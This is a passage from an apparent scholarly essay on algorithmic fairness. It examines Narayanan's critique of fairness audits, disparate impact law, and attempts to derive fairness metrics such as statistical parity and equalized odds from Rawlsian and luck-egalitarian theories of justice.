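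Narayanan's most detailed case is hiring. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants advertise that it has passed a bias audit. Such an audit compares how the software treats different groups but does not check whether high scorers become good employees. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test this. Some products score applicants on a recorded video interview, or on how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Bavarian journalists found that Retorio, a video tool, scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate or glasses to the candidate's face.

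Software that rejected seven in ten applicants at random would be useless, but on average it would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. Narayanan thinks it would still harm applicants, because it is demeaning to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. Employers mostly use these products to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls on poorer people, but an audit of one employer's software can't detect a difference between occupations. Narayanan calls fairness in such cases "a bandage for a bandage", because employers use the software to avoid admitting they don't know how to choose staff, and the audit then distracts from whether the software works.

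Narayanan attributes the dominance of comparisons between groups mostly to incentives. These comparisons give computer scientists a clean problem, lawyers an established body of law to apply, and journalists a wrong that readers recognise at once. They also threaten companies less than demands for wider reform do. A company can often reduce a disparity by adjusting its software, whereas explanations and appeals require staff, and companies often buy the software to save on staff. As an example of harm from a lack of procedural protections such as appeals, Narayanan cites the Dutch government's use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud. The resulting scandal led the prime minister and the whole cabinet to resign in 2021.

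Narayanan concludes that the fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm. There have been some successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening program after finding that it was biased by gender, and a British police force changed a risk tool because of concern that it flagged too many people from poorer areas. The essay's conclusion is based on an experienced participant's judgment and a selection of cases. A proper count would be difficult, since outsiders may never hear of a harmful system that a company abandoned before launch.

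Even if the movement has failed, Narayanan's remedy may not be the right one. Davis and Williams also think efforts towards fairness have failed, but they propose reparation instead. The charge of narrowness applies better to what researchers usually do than to their subject, since the ordinary sense of fairness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts, allows the complaint that a tool treats everyone badly.

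### How much disparity is acceptable

In 2016, Amazon used data on cost and efficiency to choose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. Bloomberg reporters then found that the share of people living in a qualifying neighbourhood was more than twice as high among white residents as among black residents. Narayanan suspects that the software picked up the effects of segregation and unequal incomes, and considers the result unjust because it perpetuates those inequalities. But it is much less clear how far a delivery company should go to correct them.

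Suppose that in one city 80 per cent of white residents and 36 per cent of black residents live in areas that qualify. Statistical parity would require Amazon to raise the second figure to 80 per cent, unless it withdrew the service from white residents. The four-fifths threshold that American regulators use in hiring would require 64 per cent. A rule that Amazon must treat neighbourhoods alike if their delivery costs are equal might require no change. Someone who thinks the company should help repair past injustice might want it to serve the excluded areas first, even at a loss.

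Narayanan accepts that researchers can define fairness to match almost any of these answers, and thinks this is why their definitions can't settle the matter. In Narayanan's view, the choice belongs to democratic politics, meaning public debate in general and not only elections. Others had said something similar early in the field's history. Benthall, in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, a report on the field's conference that year, called the nature of fairness "an inherently political question with no compelling scientific answer".

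Narayanan extends the point to philosophy, arguing that the public will fiercely resist a criterion it finds unacceptable, however brilliantly a philosopher defends it. He says that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, and that researchers have tried to bring it in through a "back door" by presenting it as a technical correction for bias. Solon Barocas, Narayanan's co-author on the textbook, warned in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. Narayanan thinks scholars should try to change public opinion instead of informing decisions directly.

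This is sensible advice about tactics, but it does not show that philosophical arguments are irrelevant to what Amazon ought to do. Many white Americans resisted school desegregation, and their resistance was not evidence that segregation was fair. A scholar who wants to change people's minds about delivery areas also needs something to tell them, such as a good argument for a criterion. Narayanan himself made the moral judgment that Amazon's policy was unjust without waiting for a public debate.

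### Whether law can supply the norm

Politics can settle the matter through law. American law already has a doctrine, disparate impact, for policies that are neutral on their face but disadvantage one group. Selbst and colleagues explain that the four-fifths threshold is only its first step in employment cases. If a test produces a large disparity, the employer can defend the test by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. The law therefore sets no single acceptable level of disparity.

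This procedure also helps explain the audits that Narayanan criticises. Someone must show a disparity before the employer has to show that a test is related to the job, so a vendor that keeps pass rates similar across groups may never have to prove that its software can identify good workers.

Recent American policy suggests the norm is not very stable. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, on the ground that they push employers towards racial balancing. That December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for organisations that receive federal money. The doctrine remained part of employment law, because Congress had written it into statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs could still sue. But vendors that met the four-fifths threshold mainly for fear of federal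 regulators now had less reason to do so.

The episode bears out Barocas's warning about resistance. It also makes the law harder to treat as the source of the field's values, since a designer would have to decide whether to follow the statute, the agencies or the courts, and for how long. Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, had worried about the opposite problem, that legislation changes too slowly. Algorithms can sort people by patterns that don't match legally recognised categories such as race or sex, so a designer who relies on statutes will miss new kinds of discrimination.

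The law can still determine what a company must do today. But people who disagree about whether the 2025 order was right can't settle the question by citing the law, because they disagree about what the law should be. Narayanan's appeal to politics has the same difficulty, since the answer may change after each election.

### Finding values by choosing policies

Narayanan's deeper argument concerns how officials come to know what they value. In the usual picture of an organisation, leaders state their goals, find the policy that best achieves them, and then tell staff to carry it out. Machine learning appears to fit this picture well, since leaders specify a goal, software finds the best policy from past data, and no staff are needed to carry it out.

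The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that public administrators can't say in general how much safety they would give up for more freedom, because the answer depends on how much of each they have and what the alternatives are. Instead, they compare a few realistic policies that combine values in different ways, and choose one. According to Lindblom, the only practical way for them to discover their priorities is to describe the policy they would choose. They can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the goal it serves.

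In the example of groups A and B, a court official probably could not say how many missed reoffenders would justify sparing one innocent person a wrong flag. But the official could consider the proposal to cancel three-quarters of A's flags at random, which spares 75 innocent people and misses 300 more reoffenders. An official who rejects it has judged that, in this case, sparing one innocent person is not worth missing four reoffenders. The same official might accept that rate if the crimes were minor or detention lasted months, so no single number fixed in advance would fit all these choices.

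A learning algorithm, however, can't start until someone gives it a goal. Narayanan fears that if officials can't state one, the most persistent party will get its way, or programmers will pick whatever is easiest to compute. In organ transplantation, for example, doctors may want to save as many lives as possible and also to consider whether some patients are more deserving than others. Narayanan reports that the move to algorithms has favoured the first aim, with little public awareness or debate. Selbst and colleagues describe a similar shift in criminal sentencing, as do Green and Hu. Judges are supposed to balance several purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score gives them information about only one, preventing the offender from committing another crime. They may come to give that purpose more weight, although no legislature decided that they should.

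Narayanan thinks officials should state their goals in a form that software can use and the public can understand. But they should work out those goals while building the system, by looking at the policies that different goals would produce. This differs from the division of labour in which a client supplies a norm and a programmer enforces it, because the client learns what the norm should be partly from the programmer's results.

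Research can help with such comparisons. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and others estimated that using an algorithm in bail decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. They left society to choose between the two. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson addressed that choice by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention does grave harm, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention.

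Comparing whole policies can also show that an organisation should spend less on prediction. Imagine a city with $1 million for grants of $1,000 each. If it spends $200,000 on a model and 90 per cent of its grants then go to people in real need, it reaches 720 of them. Without the model, if only 75 per cent of its grants go to such people, it reaches 750. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, widening access does more good than improving the predictions. A researcher who takes the budget for grants as fixed and looks for the fairest model will not consider moving money from prediction to grants.

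These studies are in tension with the advice that scholars should change public opinion and not inform decisions directly. Stevenson and Mayson's survey can help a court decide where to set its threshold, and Narayanan recommends it partly for that reason. The survey also relies on the moral assumption that people's preferences about their own lives show how a court should weigh harm to one person against harm to another. A philosopher who thinks the state must never jail the innocent to prevent crimes by others would reject that assumption.

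Lindblom's argument still leaves work for philosophers. Many of them also revise their principles in light of particular cases, so they need not believe that anyone can rank all values in advance. An official's choice can reveal a bad priority as easily as a good one. If administrators agree on a policy that suits them but harms welfare applicants, their agreement gives the applicants no reason to accept it.

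### Who may decide

Saying that a question belongs to democratic politics raises the problem of who should take part and what they may impose on one another, which political philosophers have long debated. The philosopher Seth Lazar, whose work Narayanan cites, argues that power over people is legitimate only if members of the political community can tell that those who use it have proper authority and use it properly. On this view, people who exercise power through algorithms owe the community explanations.

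Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks what kind of explanation should count as adequate. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and the bank tells the applicant that its methods are scientifically rigorous. The applicant replies that it is wrong to judge one person by how other people have behaved. Accountability becomes an empty formality if the bank's standards prevail, but if the applicant's prevail, anyone with unusual views can veto a responsible system.

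Binns's solution is public reason, an idea with roots in Rousseau and Kant that Rawls developed in his later work. It requires people who make rules for others to justify those rules by principles that all reasonable citizens can share, without relying on a disputed religion or moral doctrine. A landlord could not defend a program that scores tenants by their faith, even if the program had learned the pattern from past decisions. The same restriction applies to complaints, so tenants who used to get better housing because of their religion could not object that a corrected program takes away their advantage.

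Public reason works well in these cases because one side has no acceptable argument. It is less helpful in the COMPAS dispute. Northpointe can argue that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and ProPublica can argue that innocent people should face the same risk of being wrongly flagged whatever their race. Neither principle depends on a religion or a disputed view of the good life, so both seem acceptable as public reasons. Binns calls public reason a partial answer and leaves its exact principles open. He considers the objection that laws passed by a democracy already meet this demand, and replies that legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, so the organisation using a system should still have to justify its goals.

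Wong starts with disagreements like the one over COMPAS, in which both sides are reasonable and no agreed principle settles the dispute. Each metric favours some people's interests, and Wong argues that everyone significantly affected should have a say in the choice. Selbst and colleagues also worry about who gets heard, and warn that researchers could become "accidental kingmakers" by building tools around the concerns of whichever groups they happen to know.

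Wong adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for healthcare, where even rich countries can't pay for every treatment and citizens disagree about which should come first. The procedure has four conditions:

- Decision-makers publish their choice and their reasons for it.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
- People can challenge the decision, and decision-makers revise it when they learn more.
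- A public regulator makes sure that all this happens.

Wong says Northpointe met the first condition when it defended its metric after ProPublica's article. But Wong also makes a stricter demand, that companies explain in plain language who is likely to gain or lose. Such explanations may not be enough. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that revealing how a system works and telling people what would have changed its decision can both leave them dependent on experts and officials. An applicant may learn that another $2,000 of income would have secured the loan, but not whether the bank was right to give income so much weight.

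The second condition is the hardest to apply, because it does not define a fair-minded person. Wong therefore considers Gabriele Badano's replacement, which requires decision-makers to look for a choice that every reasonable person could accept. In practice, they should prefer the option most acceptable to the people who like it least.

In the example of groups A and B, Badano's condition would count heavily against the lottery that equalises error rates by flagging more people in B. The 100 innocent people flagged in A would still have their complaint, and another 120 people in B would have the same one. The condition is less decisive about cancelling three-quarters of A's flags, because some of the additional reoffenders the tool missed would have victims. It does not settle whether someone wrongly jailed has a stronger complaint than someone robbed or assaulted.

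Badano takes from the moral philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon the idea that a benefit to society as a whole can't override the claims of the people who lose most. Utilitarians would reject this idea because they think the total benefit is what matters. A procedure that relied on it would therefore take a side in one of the main disagreements about justice, even though the procedure is meant for people who disagree about justice.

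## Whether a theory of justice can pick out a metric

If a theory of justice implied either ProPublica's metric or Northpointe's, courts would not need a committee to choose between them. People who think fair machine learning needs political philosophy tend to hope for such a result, while people who leave values to the client or the voters tend to doubt there is one. Several groups have tried to derive metrics from theories. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, by Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), is the most complete attempt. It builds on the work of the economist John Roemer, whom Dwork and colleagues had cited and who made equality of opportunity measurable.

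### Circumstance and effort

Roemer divides the causes of a person's outcome into circumstances, such as their parents' income, for which society should not hold them accountable, and effort, for which it should. Effort in this technical sense includes talent if one thinks people may fairly gain from being talented. Opportunities are equal when outcomes depend only on effort.

Write F(u | c, e) for the share of people with circumstance c and effort e whose outcome is worth u or less to them. What Heidari and colleagues call the Rawlsian condition is that, for every level of effort and any two circumstances c and c′,

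F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

Among men and women who make the same effort, outcomes may differ from person to person, but if one in ten of the men ends up poor, one in ten of the women must too.

Luck egalitarians may object that circumstances also affect how much effort people make. A child who shares a bedroom with three others will probably study less. Roemer therefore measures a person's effort by their rank among people in the same circumstances. The luck-egalitarian condition is the same equation with this rank, π, in place of e.

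Suppose years of education count as effort and sex as circumstance. Alice and Bob have five years each, Anna has three and Ben has seven. The Rawlsian condition gives Alice and Bob the same prospects. The luck-egalitarian condition gives Alice the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first among applicants of their own sex. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

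To apply this to prediction, Heidari and colleagues treat the model as the social policy and features such as race as circumstance. They replace effort with d, the benefit a person deserves. The two conditions apply to the difference u = a − d, where a is the benefit the person actually gets. If a model gave everyone exactly what they deserved, every u would be zero. Real models make mistakes, which help some people and harm others. The conditions require that equally deserving people have the same chance of gaining or losing from these mistakes, whatever their group.

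### From desert to a metric

To derive equalized odds for a court, let a be 1 for a defendant whom the tool clears and 0 for one it flags. Assume that desert depends on conduct, so d is 1 for defendants who will not reoffend and 0 for those who will. Among those who will not reoffend, u is 0 for anyone the tool clears and −1 for anyone it flags. The Rawlsian condition requires the share with −1 to be equal across groups, which means equal false positive rates. Among those who will reoffend, u is 1 for anyone the tool clears, so the condition also requires equal false negative rates.

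If everyone deserves the same, the condition no longer separates people by conduct. It then requires the tool to clear the same share of each group, which is statistical parity.

A third metric comes from reversing the roles of prediction and outcome. If people deserve whatever the tool predicts for them, and their actual benefit depends on what they go on to do, then people with the same prediction must be equally likely to reoffend in either group. Heidari and colleagues call this predictive value parity. It is stricter than Northpointe's predictive parity because it covers cleared people as well as flagged ones. They derive it from the luck-egalitarian condition rather than the Rawlsian one, because they hold that Rawlsian effort cannot depend on the model used to judge people.

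The table applies these assumptions to the tool that assesses groups A and B. It includes a fourth metric, equal accuracy, which follows if everyone deserves the same and every mistake changes a person's benefit by the same amount.

| Assumption about desert | Assumption about benefit | Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone deserves the same | Being cleared is a benefit | Statistical parity | Clears 500 of 1,000 | Clears 800 of 1,000 |
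| Desert follows conduct | Being cleared is a benefit | Equalized odds | Clears 400 of 500 non-reoffenders and 100 of 500 reoffenders | Clears 760 of 800 non-reoffenders and 40 of 200 reoffenders |
| Desert follows the prediction | Not reoffending is a benefit | Predictive value parity | 400 of 500 cleared people and 100 of 500 flagged people do not reoffend | 760 of 800 cleared people and 40 of 200 flagged people do not reoffend |
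| Everyone deserves the same | Every mistake counts alike | Equal accuracy | 200 mistakes in 1,000 | 80 mistakes in 1,000 |

The tool fails all four. The figures in the second and third rows match only because the number of people the tool flags in each group happens to equal the number who reoffend. The assumptions matter more when someone tries to fix the tool. If everyone deserves release equally, it should clear 300 more people in A, whether or not they will reoffend. If what people deserve depends on their conduct, it should clear 75 more, all non-reoffenders.

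Heidari and colleagues reinterpret the impossibility theorems by arguing that equalized odds and predictive value parity rest on different assumptions about what people deserve. Usually at most one of these sets of assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so a designer who has decided which to accept has no moral reason to want both metrics.

### How much the theory contributes

Three of the four metrics come from the same Rawlsian condition, so the choice between them depends on assumptions about desert and benefit. Heidari and colleagues take no position on the hardest part of the question, which is what belongs to circumstance and what to effort, but they mention Roemer's proposal that each society should decide this democratically.

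The luck-egalitarian theory contributes even less. Its distinctive idea is to compare people by rank within their own group, but the derivation of predictive value parity treats "flagged" and "cleared" as the only two ranks, although the tool flags half of A and only a fifth of B. If each group is lined up with the flagged people at the bottom, the 300th person from the bottom is flagged in A but not in B. Roemer's method would compare these two people, whereas predictive value parity compares flagged people with flagged people. If "flagged" counts as one rank however many people it covers, ranking makes no difference, leaving only the Rawlsian condition without its ban on letting desert depend on the model. Ranking each group by risk and treating equal ranks alike would lead to statistical parity instead.

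Still, the framework can rule out a metric in settings where some of the assumptions behind it are plainly false. Heidari and colleagues describe an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to try again, so software predicts from their study habits whether they will pass. The prediction itself neither benefits nor harms a student, and students are responsible for how they study. Both assumptions behind predictive value parity therefore hold, and a prediction of "pass" should be equally reliable for every group.

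Neither assumption fits COMPAS. Defendants did not choose their families, which affect the score, and a high score can do harm if a judge relies on it. On this framework, Northpointe's metric has no justification in a bail court. Northpointe could reply that the metric was never about desert and only ensures that a score means the same thing for everyone. ProPublica's metric is not automatically justified either. It assumes that people deserve detention for what they will do later, which the data measure by arrests. Someone who takes the presumption of innocence seriously might say that all defendants equally deserve release before trial. That supports statistical parity, which a court could achieve by releasing everybody.

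### Where the disparity came from

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) start from that metric and look for the conditions that would justify it. Sorelle Friedler and others had argued for hiring two equally able groups at the same rate when CVs and test scores underrate one of them.

Hertweck and colleagues add a stage before anyone measures ability, in which innate potential develops into adult ability. Two groups might be born with the same potential, but one might reach adulthood less qualified because its members were too poor to take unpaid internships. They call such influences "life's bias", and some of them are unjust. This suggests that an employer should enforce statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust.

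Employers need a theory of justice to apply the word "unjust". Suppose that parents in one ethnic group read to their children at bedtime more often, and that the children do better at work as a result. A luck egalitarian would call the gap unjust, because children do not choose their parents. But some philosophers think that advantages from bedtime reading are never unjust. Two employers with identical data could therefore apply the rule and reach opposite conclusions about statistical parity. The theory makes a clearer difference in this derivation than in any of the others.

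However, Hertweck and colleagues then show that the rule is false. In their first counterexample, pollution in poor neighbourhoods causes a severe congenital disorder. Discrimination has confined one group to these neighbourhoods, so its babies have the disorder more often, although both groups began with the same risk. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines, and a test predicts perfectly who needs it. The rule calls for statistical parity. But to treat both groups at the same rate, doctors would have to withhold the treatment from a baby who needs it or give it to one who does not, which nobody has any reason to want. Real tests are not perfect, but a single exception is enough to refute a rule that is supposed to hold in every case.

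The second counterexample goes the other way. After a flood, drones rescue people from a crowded city and its thinly populated suburbs, where different groups live, though not because of any injustice. Hertweck and colleagues argue that everyone equally deserves rescue, so the groups should have equal chances of it. They admit that this case is less robust than the first. Suppose each area has 1,000 stranded people and there are 120 flights, each of which can save five people in the city or one in the suburbs. Sending every flight to the city would save 600 people. Equal chances would require sending 20 flights to the city and 100 to the suburbs, which would save only 200. Few people would accept 400 more deaths for the sake of parity. Hertweck and colleagues recommend a compromise between equal chances and the number saved.

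The first example alone shows that the history of a disparity does not determine which metric to use. One also has to know how the decision will affect people.

### What a decision is worth

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, build those effects into a general definition of group fairness. To use it, a designer makes four choices:

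- how much each combination of decision and outcome benefits or harms the person;
- which groups to compare;
- which people have equal claims, for example because they would all repay a loan;
- what pattern the benefits should follow, such as equality between groups or the best possible result for the worst-off group.

The standard metrics are all special cases in which equality is taken to be the right pattern. Statistical parity results if everyone has the same claim and a positive decision is worth the same to everyone. Equalized odds results if claims depend on a person's actual outcome, and predictive parity results if claims depend on the decision.

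This makes a metric's assumptions easier to see. A bank that adopts Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity metric assumes that every loan is worth the same to its recipient and that only people who would repay have a claim to one. The bank need not consider what happens to people who default, although default can leave them worse off than a refusal would have.

In Baumann and colleagues' main example, a hospital has a new cancer drug. A patient who takes it without side effects loses no healthy life over the next year. An untreated patient loses 0.4 of a healthy year, and a treated patient who has side effects loses 0.8. The hospital treats anyone with a better than even chance of avoiding side effects. Fewer patients from a minority qualify, because the clinical trials did not represent that minority well.

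Statistical parity could harm patients here, although it might seem right because nobody deserves cancer more than anyone else. The hospital already treats every minority patient whom the drug would be likely to help, so to reach parity it might treat someone with only a 30 per cent chance of avoiding side effects. That patient's expected loss would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of a year, compared with 0.4 without treatment. If the hospital also treated fewer majority patients, both groups would be worse off.

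The example is persuasive, but it depends mostly on the four numbers. If side effects took away only 0.5 of a year, the same patient would expect to lose 0.35 of a year to them and should take the drug. Expanding treatment would then help the minority, even though the theory of justice had not changed. Heidari and colleagues assume that a positive decision benefits everyone equally, but they illustrate statistical parity with a medical examination that benefits only people who have the disease.

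Baumann and colleagues prefer maximin, the rule of choosing the distribution that is best for the worst-off group. This avoids levelling down, but if being flagged harms a defendant and the calculation covers only defendants, the best policy for group A is to flag nobody. To avoid this, someone has to include the victims of crime in the calculation or set a limit on errors. A similar proposal by Heidari and colleagues sets such a limit. It maximises the average benefit of the worst-off group while keeping prediction error below a cap. The cap determines how far the court may go to help A, and neither Rawls nor Roemer gives a value for it.

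They tested their proposal on data about crime in 1,994 American communities. A model designed to equalize errors between white and non-white neighbourhoods soon closed most of the gap, but it left the disadvantaged neighbourhoods far worse off than the model they proposed. But they had invented the measure of benefit for the test. It rewarded non-white neighbourhoods for low crime predictions, whether or not the predictions were correct. It also based desert on actual crime in non-white neighbourhoods but on predicted crime in white ones. The test shows that equalizing errors can fail to produce high welfare, but not how often this happens in practice.

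### One theory, many metrics

A philosopher might reply that the theories seem indecisive only because computer scientists have reduced them to equations. In *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) object that Heidari and colleagues' proofs hide the moral views that practitioners need to discuss. The paper instead arranges versions of equality of opportunity along a spectrum.

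Formal equality of opportunity, at one end, gives positions to the people who are best qualified now. It requires selectors to ignore irrelevant traits such as race and to use tests that are equally accurate for every group. It places no conditions on how people became qualified, so it permits a medical school entrance exam that only wealthy families can afford to prepare for. It also lets early losses accumulate. If a bank charges a borrower with bad credit a high rate and the borrower defaults, the next loan will be on even worse terms.

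Substantive equality of opportunity, at the other end, means giving people a fair chance to become qualified. Its supporters treat each job or university place as a chance to develop skills, and try to distribute these chances fairly. Arif Khan and colleagues recommend a mostly formal approach for bank loans and a more substantive one for universities, since education is itself a way of becoming qualified. A law firm could combine the two by requiring a paralegal certificate and then choosing interviewees by lottery.

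This is reasonable advice about what an institution should aim for, but it rarely settles which formula to use. Formal equality requires a risk tool to be equally accurate for both races, but ProPublica and Northpointe each measured that accuracy differently. Arif Khan and colleagues report that the field has used both statistical parity and equalized odds to express Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, on the assumption that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. But if that assumption implies equal rates of success, as they say, it supports only statistical parity, because equalized odds allows those rates to differ.

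Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, propose a more explicit procedure in which a designer first chooses a conception of fairness that serves the concept's purpose in a given setting, then looks for measurable quantities that capture it. Their main example applies Rawls's difference principle to bank loans. Simulations by Lydia Liu and others had shown that statistical parity can harm a disadvantaged group by giving its members loans they cannot repay. Since these bad loans do the most damage, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recommend equal false positive rates, meaning that the same share of would-be defaulters in each group get loans. In medical diagnosis, a missed illness may do the most damage, so false negatives could matter more. For hiring, they use fair equality of opportunity, which they think requires a causal metric to check that social origin has no effect.

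The difference principle concerns how well off the worst-off group is, and does not require equal error rates. Suppose a bank lends to 20 of 100 would-be defaulters in a poor group and 10 of 100 in a rich one. It could equalize the rates by making ten more bad loans to the rich group, which would do nothing for the poor. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge this, but think that equalizing the rates while keeping the model accurate is very likely to benefit the worst-off group too. If it does not, they would measure that group's finances directly. Their recommendation therefore depends on the simulations at least as much as on Rawls. They also note that the derivation they draw on gives no argument for choosing Rawls beyond his influence.

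Rawls's second principle has now produced at least six metrics:

| Part of Rawls's theory | Added assumption | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Fair equality of opportunity | Everyone deserves the same | Statistical parity |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Desert follows the actual outcome | Equalized odds |
| Fair equality of opportunity | Social origin must not affect hiring | A causal metric |
| Difference principle | Loans that people cannot repay do the most harm | Equal false positive rates |
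| Difference principle | Missed diagnoses do the most harm | Equal false negative rates |
| Difference principle | Group averages show who is worst off | Highest expected benefit for the worst-off group |

Some of these differences are harmless, because a theory can sensibly have different implications for a bank and a hospital. But the first two rows can imply conflicting requirements for one employer considering the same applicants. Whether each row is faithful to Rawls is a separate question.

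Principles from outside Rawls's theory can also be read in more than one way. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe work on insurance that begins with Aristotle's maxim to treat like cases alike. One reading is that everyone in the scheme should share the risks equally, and another is that only people with similar risks should share the costs. If half the drivers in a scheme cost $200 a year on average and the other half cost $600, everyone would pay a premium of $400 under the first reading. Under the second, the safer half would pay $200 and the rest would pay $600.

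### How much overlap there is

The same metric can also be attributed to different political ideas. Heidari and colleagues derive statistical parity from their Rawlsian condition, and others have linked it to a general belief in equality. Ferrara reports that researchers have often used it to express the liberal idea of equal treatment, citing Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick among others. Ferrara objects that this misrepresents liberalism, since a model may have to favour individuals from one group to make outcomes equal.

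Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, examined the links between theories of justice and fairness metrics more systematically. They stated five principles of distributive justice as rules for allocating a resource: strict equality, desert, sufficiency, priority for the worse off, and equality of opportunity. They discussed luck egalitarianism separately. They then judged which principle, if any, each of ten common metrics expressed.

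Kuppler and colleagues called the connection between theories of justice and fairness metrics "weak" and found only two links. Metrics based on errors, including equalized odds and predictive parity, apply equality of opportunity to the distribution of mistakes. Statistical parity and a variant of it express luck egalitarianism. No metric on their list matched sufficiency or priority. Kuppler and colleagues believe that Heidari and colleagues agree with them about statistical parity, but Heidari and colleagues class it as Rawlsian. Matching metrics to theories requires judgment, so another careful reader could match them differently.

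Kuppler and colleagues doubt that either link justifies a metric. Equalized odds lets a tool err more often about reoffenders than about non-reoffenders, as long as each error rate is the same in both groups. Kuppler and colleagues see no reason why anyone should face a higher risk of error than anyone else. Their objection is reasonable when an error denies help to someone who needs it. It is less convincing in court, where a reoffender whom the tool clears by mistake has no grounds for complaint.

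Their objection to statistical parity is stronger. Suppose an employment agency has 600 training places and can predict perfectly who would stay unemployed without training. Because employers discriminate, 400 out of 1,000 women and 200 out of 1,000 men would stay unemployed. Statistical parity gives each sex 300 places, so 100 women who need training go without it, and 100 men who would have found work anyway take their places.

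Kuppler and colleagues conclude that a model should describe the world as accurately as possible, including its injustices, and that a separate rule should then determine who gets what. Most of the moral argument would be about that rule. This separation is useful and works well for the agency, but it does not remove the problem of metrics when prediction is imperfect. Even the best available model will make more mistakes about some groups than about others, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

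### Information that the data lack

Even a theory that implied one metric might be impossible to apply. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly observe what a person deserves, and they assume some function can estimate it from the available data. Hertweck and colleagues' rule requires knowledge of innate potential, which is even harder to determine than ability. An employer can see that an applicant has five years of education, but not whether the applicant could have had seven.

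Arif Khan and colleagues doubt that the distinction between effort and circumstance can always be drawn, even with perfect records. They imagine a talented child in a circus family who practises hard. The family notices and gives the child more training, which leads the child to practise even harder. The resulting skill comes from both effort and luck, and there is no fact about how much comes from each. They add that an employer needs people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified with better luck.

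Roemer's method avoids part of this difficulty, because it needs only a list of circumstances and a ranking within each group. The list has to be short, though. Ten yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether a person's parents went to university, produce 1,024 possible groups. If 1,000 applicants were spread evenly among them, hardly anyone would have a competitor in their group, so nearly everyone would rank first. But with only one or two circumstances, a rich applicant and a poor one may fall into the same group. Arif Khan and colleagues point out that the method also gives no way to choose between the top candidates of different groups.

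Information about benefit and harm is easier to get. Health economists already estimate how many healthy years people lose to an illness, which is the measure Baumann and colleagues use, and a bank could find out what happens to borrowers who default. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* restates their framework, adds two case studies, and likewise presents the framework as a way to reveal the moral choices behind a metric. Better data can show how a decision affects people, but not which of them have a claim to benefit from it.

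### Metrics as tests of departures from justice

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, whose authors also wrote the paper on statistical parity, argues that earlier derivations misunderstood how metrics relate to theories of justice. These theories are mostly about how individuals should fare, while fairness metrics compare groups, so a metric cannot express such a theory directly. On this account, a metric instead tests whether a system's departures from a just distribution, which no real system achieves exactly, fall unfairly on some groups.

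Suppose every student in a class deserves a B, but the teacher gives Bs to a large group of students and Cs to a small group. Most students get the grade they deserve, so the class as a whole comes close to the ideal, but comparing the groups shows that all the mistakes fall on the small one. Conversely, if a bank clerk decides loans by tossing a coin, no group of applicants is at a disadvantage, but many individuals do not get what they deserve.

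A theory of justice still affects what to measure. Suppose justice requires everyone to have enough food to survive. In one group, 95 people out of 100 have just enough and five have almost none. In another, 95 have slightly too little and five have a great deal. The second group may have the higher average even though nearly all its members are starving. A sufficientarian should therefore compare the share of people who have enough, not the averages.

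The paper concedes that a theory of justice does not completely settle which measure to use. Someone who accepts maximin could require that members of each group be equally likely to fall among the worst-off 5 per cent of the population, or that the worst-off 5 per cent within each group fare equally well. Maximin alone does not favour either test. If distributing departures from the ideal more fairly would take the system further from it, the designer has to weigh fairness against closeness to the ideal, which the paper also treats as a moral question.

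This account fits the COMPAS dispute better than the earlier derivations, but does not resolve the dispute. Suppose both sides agree that, ideally, a court would detain only people who will reoffend. In the example, the tool departs from this ideal 100 times in A and 40 times in B. The two sides would still disagree about whether to divide these mistakes by the number of people who will not reoffend or by the number flagged.

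## Whether the field misreads Rawls

People have drawn six metrics from Rawls's second principle. He can hardly have meant all of them, and he may not have meant any. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia has called Rawls AI's favourite philosopher, but several critics doubt that the field has read him carefully.

Arif Khan and colleagues find "a naïve understanding of philosophical theories" in the field and confusion about where those theories apply. They also complain that a typical paper takes a definition from a philosopher and then offers proofs instead of moral reasons. These faults are separate, since a researcher can misread Rawls and still propose a good metric, or quote him accurately and give no reason to apply his principle to a bank.

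One cited example of misreading concerns libertarianism rather than Rawls. Heidari and colleagues included libertarianism among the versions of equal opportunity in their paper on Roemer. A libertarian would let an employer refuse to hire black applicants, so the view does not equalize anything. But Arif Khan and colleagues trace the classification to the philosopher Richard Arneson, so in this case the computer scientists may have read the philosophy and followed it.

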